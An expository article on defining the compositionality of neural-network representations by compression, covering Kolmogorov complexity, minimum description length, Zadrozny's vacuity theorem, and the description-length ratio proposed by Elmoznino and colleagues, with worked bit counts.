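# Defining the compositionality of representations by compression

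## Representations, codes and shortest descriptions

A complex expression is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Someone who knows the words and grammar of English can understand "the red bicycle under the bridge" without having encountered the phrase before. Linguists and philosophers developed the idea for sentences. Cognitive scientists extended it to thought, notably through Jerry Fodor's 1975 conjecture that thinking takes place in a "language of thought" with its own combinable symbols. Machine-learning researchers now apply compositionality to the activity inside artificial neural networks.

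Compositionality is hard to define in a neural network, because the network's activity consists of numbers and nothing in it marks where one "word" ends and the next begins. One line of work tries to define it exactly by asking how short a description of those numbers can be. Its main proposal, a ratio of two description lengths, comes from *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024), by Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The proposal uses a few concepts from information theory and the theory of computation.

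### What a representation is

A trained image classifier passes each picture through a series of layers. A layer with D units represents the picture as a list of D numbers, the activations of those units. Stacking the lists for N pictures gives a table with N rows and D columns, which the literature writes as Z. Row n, written zₙ, is the layer's response to picture n, and each column holds one unit's activations across all the pictures. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) and the benchmark *ReSi* (2024) both follow this convention, which is standard for comparing networks. The rows can also hold recordings from a region of the brain. Z contains neither the pictures nor the network's weights, so whether a representation is compositional depends only on the numbers in the table.

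People ask what makes a representation compositional mainly because a good answer would explain how models handle new combinations of familiar things. Elmoznino and colleagues give the example of a vision model that has seen cows and beaches, but never a cow on a beach. If the layer's vector for a scene is the sum of one vector for the foreground object and another for the background, adding the vectors for cow and beach gives a sensible vector for the new scene. If every pairing instead has its own unrelated vector, the vectors for cows in fields and umbrellas on beaches don't determine what the vector for a cow on a beach should be.

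Telling these two cases apart requires looking at the whole table, because a single row is a string of decimals in both. In the first case, a few part vectors and a rule can replace a long list of rows. Compression-based definitions try to measure that saving in bits.

### Codes and the price of an event

A code is a rule, agreed in advance between a sender and a receiver, that assigns each possible message its own string of binary digits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use four messages, numbered 1 to 4, with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The sequence 1, 4, 2, 1 becomes 0111100. The receiver can split this into codewords without separators because no codeword is the beginning of another. A code with that property is called a prefix code. Every prefix code satisfies the Kraft inequality, which says that the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all codewords,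 where l is the length of each, cannot exceed 1. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so shortening one codeword would require lengthening another.

Numbers that sum to 1 can be treated as probabilities, which links codes to probability distributions. For any probability distribution, there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, apart from rounding to whole digits. An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. If the four messages above occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code averages 1.75 bits per message, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives every message two digits. No prefix code has a shorter average length, and a code based on the wrong probabilities has a longer one.

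Most of these lengths are not whole numbers, but rounding adds at most one bit over an entire sequence. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the statistician Peter Grünwald therefore allows fractional bits and ignores the codewords themselves. The sum of −log₂ p over a dataset is also the negative log-likelihood, which many neural networks are trained to minimize. A network that assigns higher probability to the data thus encodes it in fewer bits.

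This theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, assumes a known source of messages. If a source can emit only two messages, Shannon's measure gives it at most one bit, even if each message is a long novel. The table Z is a single object with no agreed probability distribution, so measuring its information requires a different concept.

### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found that concept independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a finite string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

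K(x) = min { length(r) : U(r) = x }

Here r ranges over binary programs, and U is a fixed universal computer called the reference machine. We can think of U as a programming language. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

Grünwald's tutorial compares strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line loop in Pascal-like code prints it in 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits a character. The second string comes from tosses of a fair coin. The shortest program that prints it is almost certainly a print statement with all the digits written out, so the program is about as long as the string.

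We can say "almost certainly" because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length and far fewer short programs, each of which produces only one string. At most one string in 2ᵏ therefore has a description that saves more than k bits, and the chance that coin tosses yield a string compressible by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. This holds for any code fixed before the string is seen, but not for one invented afterwards, in which the single digit 1 could mean exactly this string.

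Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Let y be the coin-toss string and let x be the same string with every digit flipped. Describing either string alone takes about 10,000 bits, but describing x given y takes only the few bits needed for an instruction to flip the digits. The shortest description of both strings together has length K(y) + K(x|y), up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of their length. Small terms like this appear throughout the theory. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) drop them in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, assuming that they are too small to reverse the differences of interest.

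### Two-part codes and minimum description length

A third string in Grünwald's tutorial falls between the other two. It also has 10,000 digits, roughly one in five of them a 1, but it has no further pattern, so no loop will print it. It still has a shorter description, which consists of two parts. The first part states a model, in which the digits are independent tosses of a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/5. The second part encodes the digits with the code that belongs to this model, using 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 bits for each 0. The digits then take about 7,220 bits, plus the few bits that state the model.

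This is a two-part code. If H is a hypothesis and D the data, its length is

L(H) + L(D|H)

where the first term is the cost of stating the hypothesis and the second the cost of the data once the receiver knows it. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, tells the statistician to pick the hypothesis that makes the sum smallest. Curve fitting shows why this is sensible. Through any n points (with distinct horizontal positions) runs a polynomial of degree n − 1 that misses none of them, so L(D|H) is tiny, but its n coefficients make L(H) large. A straight line is cheap to state and leaves large errors to correct. The shortest total usually belongs to a curve somewhere in between, which also tends to predict new points better than either extreme.

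A two-part description can serve as a program, so it cannot be shorter than K of the data, apart from the small overheads already mentioned. For a large dataset of independent samples, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) equate K with the smallest two-part total, which is the number of bits needed to describe the distribution plus the number needed to encode the samples using it.

Once a hypothesis assigns probabilities, −log₂ P(D|H) is the one reasonable choice for the second term, but nothing comparable fixes the first, the length of the hypothesis. Grünwald stresses that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. The problem is acute for neural networks, where the hypothesis is a setting of perhaps millions of weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses a two-part code that requires rounding the weights to some precision, and notes that the choice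 of precision alters the balance between the terms. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) locates the same freedom in the prior over the weights, which determines how many bits each setting takes. This matters for compositionality because the rule that combines the parts is often itself a network, so its length also depends on such choices.

### Why nobody can compute K, and what one can do instead

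No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Running every program up to about the length of x and noting the shortest one that prints x doesn't work, because some programs never halt and no general method can identify them (the halting problem). Any other method leads to a contradiction. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute K for every string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs are shorter than a million bits. But the search program, at little more than 10,000 bits, would then have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) gives a stronger theorem, that any algorithm that gives answers for infinitely many strings gets at least one of them wrong.

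Upper bounds on K(x), by contrast, are easy to find. Any program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most the program's length, and a compressed file together with its decompressor is such a program. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes a procedure that lowers the bound until it equals K(x). It runs all programs shorter than x for t steps, keeps the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far, and repeats with a larger t. The bound reaches K(x) after finitely many steps, but no one can say in general how many, or certify that the bound has stopped falling.

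Practical work therefore restricts the kinds of description it considers, which makes the search feasible but misses some patterns. For example, ordinary compression software cannot compress the binary digits of π, although a short program can print as many of them as one likes. A large measured complexity may mean that an object has no pattern or that the search missed it. Measured complexities are upper bounds, so the ratio of two of them may be above or below the true ratio.

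### Rounding to finite precision

Everything so far applies to finite strings, but activations are mathematically real numbers. A typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern, and no program that halts can print them all, so we have to round. *Algorithmic Fractal Dimensions in Geometric Measure Theory* (2020) defines the complexity of a point at precision r as the number of bits needed to specify some point with rational coordinates less than 2⁻ʳ away. In practice, we cut off each coordinate after a fixed number of binary digits. Floating-point storage already does something similar.

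Probability models need the same treatment. A bell curve gives any exact value a probability of zero, hence an infinite code length. If one rounds to a grid with spacing δ, each grid value gets a probability of roughly the curve's height times δ, and it costs

−log₂(height) − log₂ δ

bits. With a grid that is fine relative to the errors, halving the typical error of a model's predictions saves about one bit per number. Halving δ adds about one bit per number, whatever the model. That second amount drops out when one subtracts the code lengths of two models at the same precision. It does not drop out when one divides them, so a ratio of code lengths means little unless its author also states the precision.

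### Short descriptions with parts and without them

We can use these tools to calculate description lengths for the example of the scenes. Suppose there are 10,000 pictures, each of which pairs one of 100 objects with one of 100 backgrounds at random, and a layer of 512 units whose activations take 16 bits each. Listing the table of activations row by row takes 81.9 million bits. If every row is exactly the sum of an object vector and a background vector, we can list the 200 part vectors instead, which takes 1.64 million bits. Naming the pair in each picture takes 2 × log₂ 100, or about 13.3 bits, which adds 133,000 bits for all the pictures. The instruction to add two vectors takes very few bits. The total is about 1.77 million bits, which is about 46 times shorter than the list.

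A table of the same size filled with the binary digits of π has a far shorter description than that, yet no piece of the program that generates it corresponds to an object or a background. A table with one row copied 10,000 times also has a short description, but it represents every picture identically. A harder case is a table whose rows all lie on one plane through the origin of the 512-dimensional space. Two direction vectors and two numbers per row describe it in roughly 340,000 bits. This description does split each row into parts, but the parts come in continuous amounts, unlike words from a vocabulary. Brevity alone cannot distinguish these tables from the scenes, so a definition of compositionality by compression must also specify which short descriptions count as descriptions in terms of parts.

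## Why "the whole is a function of its parts" excludes nothing

The standard definition of compositionality, which is also the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), mentions only parts and structure and doesn't mention length. To state it formally, let m assign a meaning to every expression, and let F be a grammar rule that joins two expressions s and t. Then m is compositional if, for every such rule, there is an operation G with

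m(F(s, t)) = G(m(s), m(t))

for all s and t that the rule can join. G has to be a function, but a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs in which no input has two outputs. It can be addition, or it can be a list of a million unrelated entries.

The formula therefore requires only that the same inputs always give the same output. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, shows that if synonyms can occur in the same places, m fails to be compositional only if replacing some part with a synonym changes the meaning of the whole. In a language without synonyms, then, every m is compositional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives an example in which "le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "le chat pue" that the skunk eats. These meanings are unrelated, but they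 are still a function of the words and the syntax, because the list assigns one meaning to each combination.

Suppose a layer gives each pairing of an object with a background its own random vector. Each vector is still a function of the object and the background, so the standard definition counts this layer as compositional, just as it does the layer that adds two part vectors.

### Zadrozny's theorem

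In *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), Zadrozny proved that any assignment of meanings can be encoded as a compositional one, and concluded that the standard definition is "formally vacuous". He argued that this holds even for cases the substitution test seems to rule out, such as idioms. "Kick the bucket" can mean to die, while "kick the pail" can't, although a pail is a bucket.

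The proof replaces the meaning of each expression s with a table, μ(s). One entry of the table pairs s itself with its old meaning, m(s). The other entries say what happens when another expression follows s. For each expression t, there is an entry that pairs μ(t) with μ(s.t), where s.t is s followed by t. It follows that

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The left-hand equation expresses compositionality, since looking up the new meaning of t in the table for s gives the new meaning of the combination. The right-hand equation means that we can always recover the old meaning from the new one.

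Zadrozny applies this to "high seas", which means the open sea and has little to do with height. The new meaning of "high" is a table with entries that map "wall" to a high wall and "seas" to the open sea. He compares this to defining a numerical function by listing its values, with f(1) = 32, f(2) = 14732, f(3) = 1 and so on, which does define a function but not an interesting one.

If an expression can combine with itself, its table contains itself as an input. Standard set theory doesn't allow this, so Zadrozny uses a variant that does, in which the equations defining the tables have exactly one solution. Requiring the meanings to be computable doesn't block the construction. If one program can list the expressions and another can compute their old meanings, a third can compute the tables.

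### The replies, and what survives

Westerståhl accepts the theorem but denies that it shows anything about compositionality. Compositionality fails when two expressions have the same meaning but putting each in front of the same third expression gives different meanings. The theorem's new meanings are tables, and the tables for these two expressions differ, if only because each contains an entry for the expression itself. The two are then no longer synonyms, so the failure disappears, but nobody has given a reason to think that they differ in meaning. A much simpler way to get the same effect is to take the new meaning of an expression to be the pair of the expression and its old meaning. No two expressions then share a meaning, so the new assignment is compositional, and the old meanings are easy to recover. Westerståhl argues that nobody would be impressed by this, and that the theorem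 deserves no more credit.

Kazmi and Pelletier objected in the same year that μ is not a meaning function for the original language, and that mapping every expression to itself would do just as well. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, reply that semanticists routinely replace simple meanings with functions, and that mapping expressions to themselves assigns them no meanings, whereas μ does. They also prove that a variant of μ gives two expressions the same table whenever each can replace the other everywhere without changing the original meanings. If two expressions cannot replace each other in this way, no compositional function could give them the same value. This is correct, but it supports Westerståhl, because when synonyms cannot replace each other without changing the original meanings, the original assignment isn't compositional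 and only a different assignment can be.

In one of Zadrozny's examples, a grammar builds numerals by putting a digit in front of an existing numeral, and the meaning of a numeral is its value. He proves that no polynomial in the values of the digit and the existing numeral gives the value of the longer one. In fact no function does, because the grammar allows leading zeros. The numerals 5 and 05 have the same value, but putting a 1 in front of them gives 15 and 105. The theorem makes the meanings compositional only by giving 5 and 05 different meanings, which are tables rather than numbers. A grammar that adds the new digit at the end avoids this problem, because the new value is always ten times the old value plus the digit.

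The principle is therefore a real but weak condition as long as the syntax and all the meanings are fixed in advance. It stops being one if a theorist may adjust any of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this happens in each case. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that replacing the syntactic rules can make an assignment of meanings compositional for any set of expressions that a program can list. Zadrozny's theorem instead relies on replacing the meanings of the parts. Paul Horwich showed in 1997 that if we are permissive enough about what whole sentences mean, any choice of word meanings is acceptable. Kracht fairly objects that the notion of compositionality in Janssen's proof does not match our intuitions, but this leaves open what the right notion is.

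For a neural representation, the activations serve as the meanings and are fixed, but the table Z doesn't specify a syntax. We have to choose the parts ourselves, so Janssen's result is the most relevant one here. Even when the parts are fixed, a table can satisfy the principle without having any pattern, as the random scenes show.

Zadrozny's first remedy was to restrict the operation G to a particular class of functions, such as polynomials of degree one. This works for the numerals, but somebody has to choose the class, and one that suits arithmetic may not suit English. The theorem also doesn't limit the complexity of the calculation needed to recover the old meanings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Compositionality* points out. Zadrozny's second remedy was to count the length of the description.

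### Counting symbols

Zadrozny's *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* uses a small artificial corpus of 1,000 two-word sentences, which pair each of ten verbs, including "kick", once with each of 100 nouns, including "bucket". The meaning of each sentence has the verb as its action and the noun as its object, except that "kick bucket" has the action "die" and no object.

No two words in this corpus are synonyms, so the corpus satisfies the standard principle, even with its idiom. But writing down the functions that prove this takes 29,990 symbols: 90 for a table of verb meanings, 900 for a table of noun meanings, and 29,000 for the operation that combines them, which is another table with 1,000 entries of 29 symbols each. Almost all of these symbols repeat the same pattern.

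To find something shorter, Zadrozny adapts Grünwald's algorithm for sorting words into classes. A grammar in his notation consists of rules, each a sequence of word classes. If a class name occurs twice in a rule, both occurrences must stand for the same word. A single rule can therefore assign the action V and the object N to any verb V followed by any noun N.

The algorithm starts with each word in its own class and one rule of 18 symbols for every sentence, or 18,000 symbols in total. At each step, it calculates how much merging two classes, or joining two in sequence to form a new class, would shorten the description. It carries out the operation that shortens the description most, and stops when no operation would shorten it. It merges two ordinary verbs first, because that turns 200 rules into 100, while merging two ordinary nouns only turns 20 into 10. After merging the nine ordinary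 verbs into one class, it merges the 99 ordinary nouns into another.

In its strictest version, the algorithm must replace every occurrence of any word it merges, so the idiom keeps "kick" and "bucket" from being merged with other words. The final grammar has four rules, one each for an ordinary verb with an ordinary noun, an ordinary verb with "bucket", "kick" with an ordinary noun, and "kick bucket". Including the two lists of words, the grammar is 294 symbols long.

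Zadrozny also considers three shorter grammars. The lengths below follow from his counts.

| Words kept apart from the general rule | Sentences under the general rule | Length in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| "kick" and "bucket" | 891 | 294 |
| "bucket" only | 990 | 283 |
| "kick" only | 900 | 283 |
| neither | 1,000 | 262 |

The shortest grammar also generates a literal reading of "kick bucket", which the corpus doesn't contain. The other three reproduce the corpus exactly.

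### The definition and its verdict on "kick"

On the strength of this example, Zadrozny proposes a new definition. A meaning function μ is a compositional semantics for a set S of sentences and their parts if its domain lies within S and it meets three conditions:

- (a) There is an operation ⊕ such that μ(s.t) = μ(s) ⊕ μ(t) for all s and t in the domain.
- (b) It is the shortest such encoding, in the sense of minimum description length.
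- (c) It is maximal, which means that no function with a larger domain satisfies (a) and (b).

In the example, Zadrozny leaves the idiom out of the domain of ⊕. If ⊕ combines only ordinary verbs with ordinary nouns, the semantics covers 891 sentences. Extending ⊕ to all nouns, including "bucket", raises this to 900. He takes the extended version to be the shortest and maximal one. He concludes that there is a formal basis for calling "kick", rather than "bucket", the idiomatic word, because "bucket" now belongs with the other nouns while "kick" is still outside the class of ordinary verbs.

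This conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. We could also extend ⊕ to all verbs, including "kick", and leave "bucket" out. That grammar has the same length, 283 symbols, and its general rule covers 990 sentences instead of 900. If "larger domain" in (c) means more sentences, then "bucket" is the idiomatic word. If it means a domain that includes the other one, neither domain is larger, because one covers "kick" with ordinary nouns and the other covers "bucket" with ordinary verbs. The algorithm also gives no reason to single out "kick". When Zadrozny relaxes the rule about replacing every occurrence, the algorithm produces the grammar that sets "bucket" apart. He obtains the other grammar only by skipping a merge that would have shortened the description.

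Conditions (b) and (c) have a deeper problem in how they fit together. Zadrozny writes that the idiom prevents ⊕ from being defined for every pair, but his own table of 1,000 entries defines it for every pair, including "kick bucket". A general rule with one listed exception would also cover every pair, in far fewer symbols. The exception belongs in the semantics if covering one more sentence is worth the extra symbols, but the definition gives no way to weigh coverage against length.

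The definition also admits the case it was meant to exclude. Suppose the 1,000 sentences had 1,000 unrelated meanings. No rule would be much shorter than the table, so the table would be the shortest encoding, and it would cover every sentence. Taken literally, the definition makes the table a compositional semantics for this language. The two languages differ in the length of their shortest encodings, which is about 300 symbols for the earlier language and tens of thousands for this one. Zadrozny says his definition lets us compare how compositional different meaning functions are by the size of their domains and the length of their encodings. Using length as a measure in this way works better than the definition itself, because it distinguishes the two languages.

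### What the symbol count leaves out

Zadrozny counts every symbol as one unit, whether it is a noun or a bracket. Of the 18,000 symbols in the initial grammar, 12,000 are braces, which a receiver who knows the format doesn't need. Listing the verb and noun of each sentence and the two words of its meaning, without punctuation, takes about 20 bits per sentence, or 20,000 bits in all. The final grammar uses around 120 different symbols, so a simple code needs 7 bits per symbol and about 2,060 bits for the whole grammar. Measured in bits, the saving is a factor of about 10, compared with 61 when counting symbols. That is still large, but much of the original figure came from the notation.

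The count also omits the program that produces sentences from a grammar by expanding the classes and matching up the repeated names. Zadrozny leaves it out because its size is constant. That is harmless when comparing two grammars in the same notation, but the table of 30,000 symbols needs a different and simpler program. He appeals to the invariance of Kolmogorov complexity, which holds only up to a constant that can easily exceed the 300 symbols in question.

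A two-part code should also count the bits needed to encode the data once the receiver has the grammar. Grammars that reproduce the corpus exactly need no extra bits, because the corpus contains each of their sentences once. The shortest grammar in the table generates 1,001 combinations of sentence and meaning, of which one is wrong. Identifying the wrong one takes about 10 bits, plus a short instruction to delete it, but the grammar is 21 symbols, or nearly 150 bits, shorter than the next shortest grammars. The full two-part code is therefore probably shortest with the grammar that treats "kick" as an ordinary verb and "bucket" as an ordinary noun, and lists the phrase as an exception. Zadrozny similarly suggests that, when a grammar generates too much, an expression is idiomatic if it has a more specific definition of its meaning. This seems more sensible than treating either word as the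 source of the idiom.

### Expressivity and compressibility in language evolution

Researchers on language evolution use description length for a different purpose, to explain why languages have reusable parts. Many study iterated learning, in which each learner acquires a language from the output of an earlier learner. In *Compositional Syntax from Cultural Transmission*, Henry Brighton (2002) simulated learners that choose the grammar with the shortest two-part description of what they have heard. Each learner hears only a sample of the language, so if every meaning has its own unrelated word, the words outside the sample are lost. A compositional language can survive because the learner can reconstruct the missing expressions from parts that occurred in the sample.

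A preference for short descriptions is not enough to produce such a language. Speakers could name the 1,000 combinations of action and object in Zadrozny's corpus with 1,000 unrelated words, or with 110 words and a rule for joining them, but using one word for everything would be shorter still. *Compression and Communication in the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure* (Simon Kirby and colleagues, 2015) therefore combines two pressures in a mathematical model. Learners favour languages with short descriptions (compressibility), and speakers need to tell meanings apart (expressivity). With learning alone, the languages in the model collapse towards a single word. With communication but no new learners, they keep separate, unrelated words. Compositional languages come to dominate when both pressures act.

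Kirby and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who learned an invented language for a set of pictures and then used it to communicate in pairs. The words developed reusable parts when each pair passed its language on to a new pair, but remained largely unstructured when the same two people kept using the language, even though they communicated successfully.

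## Compositionality as a ratio of description lengths

Kirby and colleagues studied expressivity and compressibility in languages, where the words are already known. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed ICML paper, combines the two in a single number for a table of activations whose "words" have not been identified. This number, called representational compositionality, is high when the table takes many bits to describe from scratch but far fewer once we have a sentence of discrete symbols for each row.

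### The assumed program

The definition starts by assuming that the shortest program that prints Z describes each row with a sentence, which is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and then converts the sentence into a vector. For a layer that represents scenes, a sentence might amount to "cow, beach". The tokens are whichever symbols make the whole description shortest, so they don't have to match words of any human language.

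The program has four parts, and the length of each is one term in the total:

- The sentence prior, p_w, assigns a probability to every possible sentence and takes K(p_w) bits to state. A prior that treats words as independent is short, while one in which each word depends on its neighbours is longer.
- The sentences, W, take K(W|p_w) bits, which is the sum of −log₂ p_w(w) over all rows. Sentences with rare words take more bits than sentences with common ones.
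- The semantics function, f, turns a sentence into a prediction of the row and takes K(f) bits. The prediction consists of a mean and a standard deviation for the numbers in the row.
- The error correction takes K(Z|W, f) bits and makes up the difference between the predicted row and the actual one. Its length is the sum of −log₂ N(z; f(w)) over all rows, where N is a normal distribution with the predicted mean and standard deviation, rounded to a grid.

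Elmoznino and colleagues liken the error correction to the "ineffability" of a thought, the part that we cannot put into words. The total is

K(Z) = min [K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)]

where the minimum is over p_w, W and f together. Suppose some of the cows in the pictures are wet, which shifts their vectors slightly. The program can leave the shift to the error correction, or it can add a token for "wet". The extra token makes f and the sentences longer but the errors smaller, so the shortest program includes it only if it saves more bits than it costs.

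The rows are assumed to be independent samples, and the program encodes each row separately. A pattern in the order of the rows, such as the similarity of consecutive frames in a film, therefore doesn't shorten the description.

### The ratio

The compositionality of Z is the length of the whole description divided by the length of what remains when we already have the sentences:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

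The denominator is the sum of the last two of the four terms, the semantics function and the error correction. Since K(Z) contains these two terms as well, the ratio equals

C(Z) = 1 + [K(p_w) + K(W|p_w)] / [K(f) + K(Z|W, f)]

The lowest possible score is 1, and there is no upper limit. A score of 2 means that the sentences and their prior take as many bits as the rest of the description.

Elmoznino and colleagues treat K(Z) as a measure of how much a representation can express, but they point out in their 2026 paper that K counts random detail as well as structure. In the rewritten ratio, only the bits in the sentences and their prior raise the compositionality score. Adding noise to a table raises K(Z), but the extra bits go into the error correction, so the score falls.

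Padding the sentences with irrelevant words doesn't raise the score either, because the shortest program leaves such words out. Nor does a complex prior raise it, even though K(p_w) is in the numerator. The shortest program contains a complex prior only if it saves more bits in the sentences than it takes to state, so the prior and the sentences together become shorter. For instance, if cows nearly always stand in fields, a prior that includes this fact reduces the bits needed to encode "field" after "cow", and C(Z) is lower than if every object appeared equally often against every background. The score thus depends on the choice of pictures as well as on the layer.

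C(Z) also depends on the number of pictures. In the earlier example of 10,000 scenes, the layer adds an object vector and a background vector. The sentences take 133,000 bits and the 200 part vectors take 1.64 million, so C(Z) is only 1.08, even though the description is 46 times shorter than the list of activations. With the same layer, a million pictures would need 13.3 million bits of sentences but the same 200 vectors, which would raise C(Z) to about 9. This growth levels off when the rows contain noise, because the error correction then grows along with the sentences.

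### A score from the paper's default settings

Elmoznino and colleagues test the definition on tables they generate themselves, for which they can calculate every term. In the simplest kind, each sentence has 16 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10. Each word has a vector of four numbers, and f joins the 16 vectors end to end into a row of 64 numbers. They draw the word vectors from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in Z, and use a precision of 0.01. They generate 1,000 rows.

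The bit counts below are calculated from the paper's formulas and settings, with the grid spacing as the precision. They do not appear in the paper.

| Part of the program | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence prior | log₂ 10 + log₂ 16 | 7 |
| Sentences | 1,000 × 16 × log₂ 10 | 53,151 |
| Semantics function | 40 numbers × 8.69 | 348 |
| Error correction | 64,000 numbers × 2.02 | about 129,500 |

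On this grid, a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 takes 8.69 bits on average. The noise has a standard deviation of one grid step, so each noise value takes about 2.02 bits. The total is about 183,000 bits, and the last two terms make up 129,850 of them. Dividing the total by that amount gives a C(Z) of 1.41.

This description could plausibly be the shortest one. Listing all 64,000 numbers without sentences would take 8.69 bits each, or 556,000 bits in total, which is three times as long. The minimization also selects single words over pairs, because treating each pair of neighbouring words as a single word would leave the length of the sentences unchanged but require vectors of eight numbers for 100 pairs, or about 7,000 bits instead of 348.

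The noise is only a hundredth the size of a typical entry in the word vectors, but it accounts for 71% of the description. Without it, C(Z) would be about 154, although the formula omits the few lines of code that look up and join the vectors, which would matter next to 348 bits. Precision has a smaller effect. Halving the grid spacing while keeping the noise the same lowers C(Z) to 1.27. A score of 1.41 therefore means little by itself, even for a table whose only structure is independent, reusable parts.

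### When the sentences are given

Sometimes the sentences already exist, as when people have written captions for the pictures. For this case Elmoznino and colleagues define the compositionality of a language system, which consists of given sentences Wᴸ and the representations that belong to them:

Cᴸ(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|Wᴸ) = K(Z) / [K(fᴸ) + K(Z|Wᴸ, fᴸ)]

Here fᴸ is the semantics function in the shortest program that prints Z when given Wᴸ. The sentences could be utterances in a natural language, with Z the brain activity they evoke. The sentences could also list the known factors behind a dataset, or come from a tokenizer, which divides text into units for a language model. Cᴸ(Z) is easier to estimate than C(Z) because the sentences are given and don't have to be searched for.

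When the sentences are fixed, the numerator is still the length of the shortest description of Z, which may use different sentences, so Cᴸ(Z) depends on how many bits the given sentences save. Captions that name the object and background in each of the 10,000 scenes give a score of 1.08, the same as C(Z). If the captions name only the objects, a program still needs about 66,000 bits to specify the backgrounds, and the score drops to 1.04. Adding the day of the week to every caption makes no difference, because fᴸ need not depend on it. A low Cᴸ(Z) may therefore mean that the captions describe the wrong parts, even though the representation has other parts that would describe it well.

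### Four faults in the standard definition

Elmoznino and colleagues find four faults in the standard definition of compositionality in terms of parts and structure.

The usual definition of compositionality assumes an expression with parts, but a row of activations has none. C(Z) takes the parts from the shortest description of Z. This prevents a theorist from choosing a syntax just to make the meanings compositional, which Janssen's theorem allows. It works only if the shortest description is unique. If two programs tied for shortest, they could divide their bits differently between the sentences and f. C(Z) would then have two values, and its definition has no rule for choosing between them.

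The standard definition also leaves "structure" unexplained. Linguists assign parse trees and parts of speech to sentences, but a sentence by itself is only a string. In the ratio, f contains whatever structure the sentences have, and it includes a parser only if the parser saves more bits than it takes to write down.

Another problem is that any function counts, even a list of unrelated entries. Such a list makes K(f) very large and the ratio C(Z) low. The list satisfies Zadrozny's definition because that definition requires only the shortest encoding, whereas the ratio depends on how long that encoding is.

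Finally, under the standard definition a language is either compositional or not, although people usually regard English as largely compositional despite its idioms and its sensitivity to context. The ratio allows for degrees. The program has to reproduce every row, so it needs bits for exceptions as well as rules. An idiom such as "kick the bucket" therefore adds some bits to f or to the error correction and lowers the score slightly.

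### Constant, modular and equivariant cases

A representation that gives every input the same vector has a simple semantics function, but nobody would call it compositional. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute its low score to its low K(Z), since it can't express anything. The rewritten ratio gives a more precise reason. A single word describes every row, and a word that is certain to occur takes zero bits. The sentences therefore contribute nothing, and C(Z) is about 1, because a simple f raises the score only if the sentences carry information.

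A modular semantics has a shorter description because it reuses the same rules across sentences. In the phrase "scared cats run", one rule combines an adjective with a noun, and another combines the resulting noun phrase with a verb. The program f needs to store each rule only once, however many sentences use it. In the paper's synthetic grammars, each rule is a matrix of 200 numbers, which takes about 1,700 bits at the precision used above. Every additional rule makes f longer and, all else being equal, lowers the score.

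A function is equivariant if a change in its input always produces a corresponding change in its output. In the simplest case, replacing "cow" with "horse" shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the background. If g is the replacement and v_g the shift, then

f(g(w)) = f(w) + v_g

The function can then store one vector for a default scene, 99 shifts that replace its object and 99 that replace its background, and compute the vectors for all 10,000 combinations from these 199. Convolutional layers in image models have a similar property, since they apply the same weights at every position. When the representation changes in a more complicated way than by a fixed shift, the change takes more bits to describe and the saving is smaller.

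The authors conclude that more and simpler equivariances mean higher compositionality. This holds if the errors and the sentences stay the same, but the effect may be tiny. In the default example, errors make up almost all of the denominator, so C(Z) would still be 1.41 even if f took no bits.

### Definitions that fix the parts or the rule

Other definitions ask how well one can reconstruct a representation from parts that are known in advance. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, assumes that every input comes with a derivation, a tree that shows how primitives such as "blue" and "triangle" combine. The researcher chooses a measure of distance, δ, and a rule for combining two vectors, such as addition. An optimizer then looks for the primitive vectors that reproduce the representations best. The tree reconstruction error is the average distance that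 remains:

TRE = min over η of (1/n) Σ δ(zᵢ, ẑ(dᵢ; η))

where η contains one vector per primitive and ẑ(dᵢ; η) combines these vectors according to the derivation dᵢ. An error of zero means that the parts and the rule reproduce every representation exactly.

Andreas also allows the optimizer to learn the rule, but proves that an unrestricted rule can make the error zero if every input has its own derivation. The rule can define the combination of two parts as whatever vector the model produces for them. He concludes that some restriction on the rule is "essentially inevitable". With the ratio, the rule f can be any function, but its length counts against the score.

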